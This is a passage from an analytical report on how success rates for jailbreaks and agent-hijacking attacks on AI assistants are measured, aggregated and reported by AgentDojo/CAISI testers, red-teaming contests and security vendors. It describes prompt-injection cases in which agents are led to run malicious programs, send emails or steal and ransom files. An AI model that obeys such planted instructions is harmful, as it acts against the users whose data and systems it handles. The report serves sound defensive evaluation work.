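The rates of 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable either, because they come from different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two judges to agree on most responses, but they did not test this. A temperature of 2.0 is twice the highest that Huang and colleagues tried, and an attacker can use it only if they control the model's settings. The judges' false positives may also have inflated both rates, since an attack counts as successful if any one of about 50 responses is judged a success.

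Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes a new jailbreak, and counts it as successful if any of many attempts works, should show that it beats repeating the plain request as many times. The bank could apply the same standard to a testing tool. If the tool achieves 80% of the goals through gradual escalation, with 50 attempts at each, the bank cannot tell whether escalation helped unless the tool also tried each plain request 50 times.

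### One name for several rates

Researchers use the names of these rates inconsistently. Suppose testers try each of three jailbreak templates once on each of ten goals. The first template works on four goals, the second on three others, and the third on two more.

| What the testers count | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 9 of 30 | 30% |
| Goals achieved by the best single template | 4 of 10 | 40% |
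| Goals achieved by any template | 9 of 10 | 90% |

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the kind of rate in the last row, while the paper that introduced the jailbreak tool GPTFuzzer uses it for the kind in the middle row. The 40% would also be too high as a forecast if the testers had chosen the best template by comparing templates on these ten goals, because the chosen template might do worse on ten new ones.

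Comparing categories within a single test raises a different problem because the goals may not be equally hard. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to setting a novice-level test on adult content and a graduate-level one on hate speech. The differences between Zscaler's probes may likewise reflect the prompts' difficulty as much as the applications' weaknesses. The comparison would make more sense if the testers drew the prompts from real conversations. The bank could then learn which kind of harmful request its assistant complies with most often in everyday use.

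Readers often cannot tell which of these problems applies. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define success rates ambiguously, and that published code often leaves out the calculation. Correcting a rate afterwards usually requires detailed logs. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the existing logs lacked the necessary information.

### The US agent-hijacking tests

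In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, published tests in which only the attacks changed. The institute was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then CAISSI. The account is now called CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

The testers used AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack and banking. In each scenario, an AI agent comes across text with a malicious instruction while doing an ordinary task. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the instruction. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks.

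The strongest of the existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. The US testers then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks and keeping others for testing. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the tasks kept for testing. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although the testers had not designed them for those.

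Both tests used the same model, so the rise from 11% to 81% reflects the newer attacks rather than a change in the model's security. The model resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor, but CAISI gives no results for the new attacks on the predecessor. The tests therefore do not show whether the upgrade would help against an attacker who adapts.

Two attack success rates may not be comparable even when the tests have the same name. CAISI's staff fixed bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios and added new malicious tasks, such as stealing all of a user's cloud files. Testers using either the original or CAISI's version could truthfully call their result an AgentDojo score.

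The testers separately examined the effect of repeating attacks for five malicious tasks, including sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious program and holding the user's files to ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25 attempts.

If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have raised the average to almost 100%. Some attacks must therefore have failed nearly every time, while others succeeded often. Making 25 attempts may be cheap for an attacker. Sending the bank's customer 25 one-penny payments with malicious reference lines would cost 25p, though the assistant would still have to read them.

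The average also gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom demand. If engineers blocked only the harmless email, the average could fall by as much as 20 points without reducing serious harm. CAISI therefore recommends looking at the rate for each task as well as the average. Stealing and deleting files had a low success rate but would do great damage, while running the malicious program was damaging and often successful.

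### Adaptive attacks and CAISI's later evaluations

Testers prepare fixed attacks in advance and tailor adaptive attacks to the target's defences. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, found that defences rated strong against fixed attacks did poorly against adaptive ones.

This is a reason for caution about one of CAISI's 2026 results. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI reports that publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded. That might mean that the model is hard to hijack, or that its developer had trained it on those attacks. CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other open-weight models. In its summary, CAISI is more cautious, calling the model "potentially more robust" than the other Chinese models it evaluated.

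CAISI has also compared models under a shared test. In 2025 NIST reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using leading US models. The full evaluation compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

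The ratio between two success rates measured by one tester is easier to interpret than two rates from different testers, but it still depends on how the tester aggregates attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time on one model and 12% on another. If an attacker makes 25 independent attempts at each goal, the chance of at least one success is 22% on the first model and 96% on the second. Counting success per goal instead of per attempt therefore reduces the ratio from 12 to a little over 4.

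CAISI treats these problems as unsolved. In January 2026 it asked the public for ways to measure and improve the security of AI agents (CAISI, 2026). Its post *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which discusses the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, recommends contests as one way to test models against people who keep looking for new attacks.

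### Different rates from one contest

That contest avoids some of the difficulties of comparing separate tests, because the same organisers tested the models over the same few weeks. Even so, its success rate depends heavily on which attempts are counted. Participants could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. Dziemian and colleagues count every attempt, which gives the overall success rate of 3.2%, but counting only submissions would have given 12.8%.

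The gap between two models also depends on the measure.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 8.5% | 0.5% | 17 to 1 |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 100% | 35% | About 3 to 1 |
| Reused attacks that succeeded | 45% | 2.5% | 18 to 1 |

Claude did better in all three rows. But a buyer who saw only the second row would underestimate how much more work it took to break Claude, and a buyer who saw only the first row might not realise that participants still succeeded in 13 of Claude's 37 scenarios.

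The last row comes from rerunning 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model. Only 44 had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, so the set was mostly attacks that worked on weaker models. The choice of attacks also changed the order lower in the ranking. Gemini had been the weakest model in the contest by a wide margin, but Alibaba's Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) both did worse than Gemini on the reused attacks.

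The mix of scenarios also affected the rates. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time in scenarios where the model operated a computer through screenshots, and 8.9% of the time where it used ordinary software tools. Kimi K2 cannot read images, so it was not tested in the screenshot scenarios. Part of the gap between Gemini's 8.5% and Kimi's 4.8% therefore comes from those scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues say that Gemini would still have had the highest rate without them, but by a much smaller margin.

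Changing a setting can change the attack success rate even when the model and the attacks stay the same. The reused attacks succeeded 30% of the time on Kimi K2 when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, and 35% when it did not, though a result for one model does not show that reasoning helps others. The organisers had turned reasoning off for most models, so a bank that turns it on would usually be using a different configuration from the one in the contest.

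Dziemian and colleagues think the ranking reflects real differences between models, because most models faced a similar number of participants and the order stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. They are much less confident about the absolute rates and warn against treating them as measures of security in real use, partly because participants spread their efforts unevenly across models and scenarios.

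### How one assistant can score 5% and 80%

Suppose two firms with equally skilled staff test the same copy of the bank's assistant, using the same criterion for success and a judge that makes no mistakes. Each firm uses 100 goals. Some are security goals, such as obtaining another customer's balance, and the rest are content goals, such as getting the assistant to recommend a rival bank.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
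|---|---|---|
| Access | Customer login | Customer login and the system prompt |
| Goal mix | 75 security, 25 content | 25 security, 75 content |
| Attempts per goal | 1 | 10 |
| Aggregation rule | Share of attempts that succeed | Share of goals with at least one success |
| Reported success rate | 5% | 80% |

A tester with only a customer login has a 3% chance of success on each attempt at a security goal and an 11% chance on each attempt at a content goal. If the tester can also read the system prompt, these chances double to 6% and 22%. The next table changes Firm A's test one feature at a time until it matches Firm B's.

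| Change | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A's test | (75 × 3% + 25 × 11%) ÷ 100 | 5% |
| Give the testers the system prompt | (75 × 6% + 25 × 22%) ÷ 100 | 10% |
| Use Firm B's goal mix | (25 × 6% + 75 × 22%) ÷ 100 | 18% |
| Make 10 attempts per goal | (250 × 6% + 750 × 22%) ÷ 1,000 | 18% |
| Count goals with at least one success | (25 × 46.1% + 75 × 91.7%) ÷ 100 | 80% |

The 46.1% and 91.7% in the last row are the chances of at least one success in ten independent attempts, 1 − 0.94^10 and 1 − 0.78^10. Making more attempts raises the expected rate only when testers count the share of goals reached at least once, rather than the share of attempts that succeed.

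The last step adds 62 points, but the effect of each choice depends on the others. If Firm A had made ten attempts per goal and used Firm B's rule, with no other changes, its rate would have risen by only 32 points, from 5% to 37%. The bank therefore cannot attribute 62 of the 75 points between the firms to the aggregation rule, or subtract a standard amount for "ten attempts" from any firm's result.

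The 80% also depends on the assumption that attempts are independent. At the other extreme, Firm B's attempts might always succeed for 18 of the goals and never for the other 82. Firm B would then report 18% under either aggregation rule.

A full log would remove most of the difference. Firm B could recalculate its results using only the first attempt at each goal and report separate rates for security and content goals, about 6% and 22%. Firm A's would be about 3% and 11%. The remaining gap comes from access to the system prompt and can be removed only if one firm repeats its test with the other's access. Chance could also move these separate rates by many percentage points, because each test has only 25 goals of one kind.

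### Tracking one system and reporting single failures

The bank can still use success rates to track changes in its own system. If it runs the same goals every month, with the same access, judge, number of attempts and aggregation rule, a sustained rise is good evidence that something has got worse. This holds even if the rate is far higher or lower than the risk from real attackers. For example, a rise after a model upgrade can show that the upgrade weakened the assistant, provided the judge is as accurate on the new model's replies as on the old one's.

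Small changes in an attack success rate may be due to chance. If an assistant's true rate stays at 5% and a bank makes 100 independent attempts each month, between one and nine will succeed in about 97% of months. A rise from 3% to 8% would therefore be weak evidence of a problem. With 1,000 attempts, the monthly rate would usually stay between about 3.7% and 6.4%.

A fixed test also becomes less informative as engineers repair the failures it finds. Gray Swan deals with this by designing new scenarios for each round of its contest, and *Beam Model Technical Report* describes scenarios matched in difficulty to tasks the best models can do today. But a lower success rate in a later round might then mean that the models are safer or that the scenarios are harder to attack. The organisers could distinguish these explanations by testing one unchanged older model in every round. The bank could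 keep one fixed set of attacks to follow the trend and commission new ones to look for weaknesses, as long as it reports the two rates separately.

Some red-team findings are useful without a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", meaning that it shows a failure is possible. If a marker planted in one bank customer's account appears in another customer's chat, the bank knows that its access controls have failed and should repair them, whether the attack works once in 10 attempts or once in 10,000. The finding does not show that a rival's assistant is safer, because the rival's testers may have stopped before they found a similar leak.

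A single failure may not recur, however. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many did not work again, though on the Claude and GPT models at least half did work again. Testers can report how often a message works when they resend it. This is also a success rate, but it describes one message sent to one system at known settings, so the bank's engineers can check it themselves.

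## Vendor-reported findings and what a comparable report would disclose

Outsiders can't check most published findings about enterprise AI the way the bank's engineers can, by resending a message to see whether it still works. This is because the systems belong to unnamed customers, and the testing firm, which often sells repairs as well as tests, keeps the logs.

### How a test result becomes a published figure

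A vendor's data includes only assistants whose companies agreed to a test. A bank may test every release or order a single test because an auditor asked for it. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), which analyses penetration tests conducted by the security firm Cobalt, found that teams with a planned testing programme are 4.5 times more likely to resolve critical findings within three days than teams that test ad hoc or for compliance. A vendor's averages will therefore change with its mix of customers, even if no customer changes its habits.

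Failure rates can also differ between first scans and retests. Suppose a vendor finds a critical failure in 80% of assistants on the first scan but in only 30% on retests, because customers have repaired some flaws. In one year it runs 100 first scans and reports a failure rate of 80%. The next year it runs 100 first scans and 300 retests, and reports 170 failures in 400 scans, or 42.5%. The vendor could announce that enterprise AI had become much safer, even though new customers' assistants fail as often as before.

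Vendors also choose which results to publish, and they have little reason to publicise a dull one. Suppose five firms each test 21 assistants from the same population, in which systems fail at a constant rate and the median time to first critical failure is 60 minutes. Their medians will differ by chance, and the shortest will typically be about 42 minutes. If only that firm publishes its result, readers will underestimate the typical time by about 30%. There is no evidence that Zscaler's 16-minute figure came about this way.

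Confidentiality makes these effects hard to detect. A bank has good reason to stay anonymous, since publicizing its unrepaired flaws would help attackers. But when CodeWall named McKinsey, McKinsey could confirm the vulnerability and respond to the claims about client data. The enterprises in Zscaler's case study could not do the same without revealing that their own systems had failed. Singapore's pilot, by contrast, named its participants but did not collect their test results.

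### Zscaler's purchase of SPLX

Zscaler owns SPLX, also known as SplxAI, the red-teaming company whose tool probably produced the 16-minute figure. It announced the acquisition on 3 November 2025 (Zscaler, 2025). CRN's *Zscaler Acquires SPLX To Boost AI Security, Governance* reports that the companies did not disclose the terms.

Buying SPLX gave Zscaler both tests and remedies. Zscaler's announcement lists more than 5,000 attack simulations, along with guardrails and "prompt hardening", which means rewriting a system prompt to resist attacks. SecurityWeek's *Zscaler Acquires AI Security Company SPLX* reports that SPLX already sold both.

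Twelve weeks later, Zscaler published the 16-minute figure and, on the same day, used it in announcing a new product suite that includes automated red teaming, prompt hardening and guardrails (Zscaler, 2026). SecurityBrief US noted that the announcement gave no further detail on the scope of the analysis or the sample size. The case study gives some of that information, but the full report also ends with three pages on Zscaler's products.

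Customers can act on a probe's findings without leaving the platform. Zscaler's manual explains how to harden the system prompt or set up guardrails, then run the probes again.

Other vendors have similar interests. In *What AI Red Teaming Looks Like Outside the Lab*, a post published by the AI security company Alice, Vorbrich and Berger (2026) argue that testing before launch is not enough and recommend three Alice products. One tests an application before launch, one filters its output in use and one keeps testing it after launch. Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2026) describes red-teaming reports designed for executives. The reports are part of a product line that also protects AI applications while they run. Cisco, whose research appears below, measured models' weaknesses with its own AI Defense product, according to IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt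 attacks* (2025).

An alarming first result helps a vendor sell both the test and the repair. After the customer buys the repair, the incentive reverses, because a vendor that sells guardrails wants the retest to show that they work. It could tune them to its own attacks to get that result. The customer can guard against both incentives by hiring a different firm for the retest.

### Whether SPLX's tool produced the data

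The case study does not name a tool, but the manual offers evidence of which one was used, beyond the matching probe names. It sorts results into the same five categories that Zscaler uses to count its 95 "pairs": security, safety, hallucination and trustworthiness, business alignment, and custom. The platform also records each attempt as passed, failed or error, where an error is a problem communicating with the target. This fits Zscaler's statement that about 199,000 attacks "completed successfully without error", and supports reading the phrase to mean only that the attacks ran, not that they succeeded against the target.

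Matching probe names do not prove who ran the tests. *Competitor Check*, a page in the manual of the software-security company Mend, describes a probe with the same name and lists the variations "Multilanguage" and "RAG Variation". More than one vendor may therefore use the same engine.

SPLX's tool is still by far the most likely source, but it is less clear whether Zscaler's staff ran it. Zscaler had owned SPLX for less than three months when it published the figures, so SPLX or its customers may have run some of the scans before the purchase.

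### Three possible meanings of "critical"

The manual also suggests what Zscaler may have meant by a critical failure. In Zscaler's *Probe Settings*, each probe has a risk priority of low, medium, high or critical. Customers can change the default priority, which depends on the type of application, such as whether it is public. Each failure has a severity, which affects the application's scores. The platform also scores the whole application from 0 to 100 and labels anything below 30 critical.

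If Zscaler used the probes' priorities to decide which failures were critical, any failure in a critical-priority probe could have counted as the first critical failure, however trivial the reply. For example, if a bank gave its off-topic probe critical priority, its assistant would fail critically by writing a poem about football. Yet Zscaler's *Business Alignment* describes the harm from off-topic answers as frustrated users, less engagement and a poor experience.

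The 16-minute figure is more likely to be based on the severity of individual failures than on the overall score, which summarises many attempts. But Zscaler's *Safety* and the business-alignment page describe results only as pass or fail, so the severity would have to come from another step, which Zscaler does not explain in the case study.

Customers can also change a failure to a pass or the reverse, mark a failure as an accepted risk, and leave attempts out of the reports they generate. They might use these controls to correct the judge's mistakes or to hide real failures. Zscaler does not say whether its published figures include customers' edits.

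### What only vendors can see

Despite these problems, vendors have evidence that nobody else can collect. Gray Swan's contests used simulated agents, and government institutes mostly test models. Finding out whether a bank's assistant leaks real documents past its real permission checks requires attacking that assistant with the bank's consent. Vendors do this for many companies, so they can notice weaknesses that recur.

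A finding can be true even if the company reporting it has a commercial interest. CodeWall was looking for customers when it described its attack on Lilli, but McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability.

Zscaler's customers can also check individual results, because the platform shows the messages behind each one and lets them export the table of attempts. Their engineers would soon notice invented failures. This gives vendors a reason to report individual failures honestly, but it is a weak check on a median across 25 enterprises, because each customer normally sees only its own results.

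One remedy is to give an outside analyst access to the confidential records, as Cobalt did with Cyentia Institute. The analyst can catch errors and prevent the vendor from choosing the calculations that make its results look best, but cannot correct for the absence of companies that never hired Cobalt or identify flaws that its testers missed.

### Cobalt's penetration tests

Cyentia Institute analysed more than 16,500 penetration tests of all kinds of software, including AI, at nearly 3,000 organisations. In tests of AI and language-model applications, 32% of findings were high risk, compared with 12% across all tests.

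Cobalt's 32% is the share of findings that are high-risk, not the share of applications with a high-risk flaw. Suppose testers find three flaws in one bank's assistant and 12 in another's, with one high-risk flaw in each. The high-risk share is 33% for the first and 8% for the second, but the second is no safer. Repairing its 11 minor flaws would raise its share to 100%. Cobalt's figure could therefore mean that AI applications have a greater number of serious flaws than other software, or that testers report fewer minor flaws in them.

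The severity labels and comparison groups also vary between Cobalt's publications. In Cobalt's *The LLM Security Blind Spot*, the 32% refers to "serious" findings, which include high and critical risks, so treating it as a rate of critical failures would overstate that rate. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) gives the 12% as the rate for every other type of system, whereas Cyentia gives it as the rate for all tests, including AI tests. The difference is probably small if AI tests are a small part of the total.

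Organisations resolved 38% of the high-risk AI findings, up from 21% the year before. They may have become better at repairing AI systems, or the mix of clients and flaws may have changed. The typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings, but the 38% is a share of findings across all organisations, so a few large clients with many unresolved flaws could lower it without affecting the 86%.

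The headline of Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* combines a 32% figure from penetration tests with a "one in five" figure from a survey. According to *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (Lagonsin, 2026), the survey covered 450 security professionals, and another 18% of organisations were unsure whether they had had an LLM security incident. The survey therefore can't show how often flaws like those found in the tests lead to incidents.

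### Cisco's tests of language models

In November 2025 Cisco published a study of open-weight models in which multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single malicious prompts. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reports multi-turn success rates of 25.86% against Google's model and up to 92.78% against Mistral's.

Press accounts and other vendors repeated the higher numbers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Weaknesses in Open-Weight LLM Models* reported that success rates could exceed 90% against "most tested defenses", although the highest rate for any model was barely above 90%. Vorbrich and Berger cite Cisco's *The State of AI Security* (2026) for a peak of 93%, apparently the Mistral result after rounding. They also cite Cisco's average of 64%, which is a better guide to the typical model.

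Cisco then tested 15 closed models, which their developers do not release for download. CFO Dive reports success rates of 2% to 65% for single prompts and 8% to 88% for multi-turn attacks. Conley and Chang (2026) found in *Proprietary Problems* that the models ranked differently on the two kinds of test.

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a single-prompt rate of 34.1% and a multi-turn rate of 7.9%, the lowest of all, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). An attacker with more messages could still start with the single prompt that works, so the lower multi-turn rate does not mean that extra messages make an attacker less successful. The two tests may have used different requests, or the multi-turn strategies may have left out prompts that Nova would have answered.

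The samples also differed in size, with 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 multi-turn conversations in Cisco's tests. If these were divided equally among the 15 models, each faced about 2,006 prompts and 97 conversations. If the 7.9% is a share of conversations, Nova's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. SiliconANGLE also mentions 6,986 multi-turn attacks, nearly five per conversation, so readers would need to know whether the rate is based on conversations or attacks.

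Turning on reasoning mode had a larger effect than this uncertainty. When Cisco enabled it in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. A bank that rents the model needs to know which figure applies to the configuration it will use.

### Four datasets side by side

| | Zscaler | Cobalt | Cisco, open-weight models | Cisco, closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
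| Sample | More than 25 enterprise environments | More than 16,500 penetration tests of all kinds | Models from developers including Google, Mistral and Microsoft | 15 models from five developers |
| Headline result | Median of 16 minutes to first critical failure | 32% of AI findings are high risk | Multi-turn success of 26% to 93% | Multi-turn success of 8% to 88% |
| Unit | System | Finding | Attack on a model | Attack on a model |
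| Attack budget | More than 222,000 attacks in total | Varies with the client's contract | More than 1,000 prompts per model | 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations in total |
| Judge | Not described | Penetration testers | Cisco's AI Defense tool | Scoring based on Cisco's own taxonomy |
| Severity rule | "Critical", undefined | "High risk" | Any disallowed output | Any successful attack |
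| What the headline leaves out | Attempts before the first failure | Share of applications with a serious flaw | Effect of an application's guardrails and permissions | Effect of an application's guardrails and permissions |

All of these results could be true of a single assistant. A scan of the bank's assistant might find a critical failure after 16 minutes. 64% of multi-turn attacks might succeed in a test of the model alone. A penetration tester might report 25 flaws in the application, eight of them (32%) high risk.

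Even Cisco's lowest multi-turn rate is compatible with Zscaler's finding that every system failed. If each conversation independently had an 8% chance of success, 100 conversations would produce at least one success more than 99.9% of the time. Neither result measures how much harm a successful attack would cause.

Lists of statistics often omit the information needed to interpret the figures. Mindgard's *The State of AI Red Teaming in 2026* (2026), a collection of 50 statistics from a company that sells automated red teaming, claims that contests identified more than 60,000 "exploit scenarios". This appears to refer to Gray Swan's first contest, which had 44 scenarios and over 62,000 successful attempts. The list also presents Mulla and colleagues' figures of 69.5% and 47.6% as proof that automation finds more vulnerabilities than people, without mentioning that the method of sorting sessions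 probably favoured automation.

### Existing guidance and standards

OWASP's red-teaming guide and its criteria for choosing vendors help a bank get its whole application tested. But two vendors could follow this advice and still use different attack budgets, judges and severity scales, so a buyer could not compare their failure rates.

Pass marks based on a list of weaknesses have the same problem. Zscaler's platform links its probes to OWASP's top ten risks for language-model applications and marks an item "non-compliant" if a related probe has failures. Suppose each attempt to extract the bank's system prompt has an independent 1% chance of success. The bank would have a 90% chance of passing after 10 attempts but only a 5% chance after 300. Customers choose between basic, medium and extended coverage, so a bank might improve its compliance result by testing less.

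CAISI advises looking at the success rate for each task as well as the average. This advice deals more directly with measurement, but it does not provide a common severity scale or require vendors to publish anything.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, has developed a benchmark that compares a model's responses to hazardous requests with and without jailbreaks. Because every model is given the same test, the results are easier to compare than those of separate red teams. But the benchmark tests models, not the applications built on them, so it would not detect a missing permission check.

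Antivirus makers have long faced similar disputes over tests of their products. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both makers and testers, has a standard that requires testers to publish a plan in advance, disclose how they funded the test, and give makers a chance to comment. Because the plan is public, a tester cannot drop a bad result without others noticing. The standard covers how testers conduct a test but leaves the choice of attacks and scoring largely to them.

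Outsiders cannot repeat a test on a bank's private assistant as they can on an antivirus program, which anyone can buy. An AI vendor could still adopt part of the antivirus approach by announcing, before it collects data, which customers' scans it will count, how long each scan will last and what it will call critical. It would not have to name the customers.

### A disclosure list for the 16-minute figure

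A vendor could publish most of the information needed for a comparison without identifying anyone. If Zscaler's data came from SPLX's platform, much of that information should already exist. The platform has fields for a target's environment (development, staging or production) and the number of requests it accepts per minute. For each attempt, the platform records the strategy, the variation, the result and the time of the verdict.

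The list below covers the conditions for comparing times and success rates, as well as the problems of selection and commercial interest. The last column applies to Zscaler's published case study and excludes anything that can only be inferred from the manual.

| Item | What the vendor should disclose | Zscaler's 16-minute case study |
|---|---|---|
| Tester and interests | Who ran and paid for the tests, and what related products they sell | **Partly stated:** credits Zscaler's red team and promotes its products, but does not say who paid |
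| Tool | Name and version | **Absent** |
| Selection | How systems entered the sample and which ones the vendor left out | **Absent** |
| Sample size | Number of organisations and systems | **Partly stated:** "25+" environments, but no clear number of systems |
| Target systems | Whether each was an application or a bare model, live or in development, with or without guardrails | **Absent** |
| Dates and retests | When the tests took place and which were first tests | **Partly stated:** gives a first-test result, but no dates or definition of a test |
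| Threat model | Who the attacker was and what access they had | **Absent** |
| Goals | What the attacks tried to achieve, with examples and the rules they would break | **Partly stated:** names ten probes without defining them |
| Attack budget | Attempts per system, speed and stopping rule | **Partly stated:** gives only the total number of attacks |
| Judge | Who or what decided success, and how often they were wrong | **Absent** |
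| Severity | The full scale and who applied it | **Absent** |
| Clock | When timing started and stopped, and whether it included breaks | **Absent** |
| Failure times | Median, spread and number of systems that survived | **Stated:** gives the median, the 90% point and the fastest time, and reports that every system failed |
| Success rates | Numerator, denominator and aggregation rule | **Partly stated:** gives percentages without the number of attempts behind each probe |
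| Technical errors | How many attempts ended in errors and how the vendor counted them | **Partly stated:** gives the number of error-free attacks, but not how the rates treat the rest |
| Outside checking | Access to logs, or to a sample of them, for an independent reviewer | **Absent** |

The most urgent omissions are the severity scale and how time was measured, because without them readers do not know what happened after 16 minutes or when the 16 minutes began. Zscaler could supply both in a few sentences. Reporting the judge's error rates would take more work, since people would have to label a sample of replies.

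A bank that buys its own test can write the list of disclosures into the contract and require the full logs, without waiting for vendors to agree on a standard. A second firm could then use the logs to repeat the attacks.
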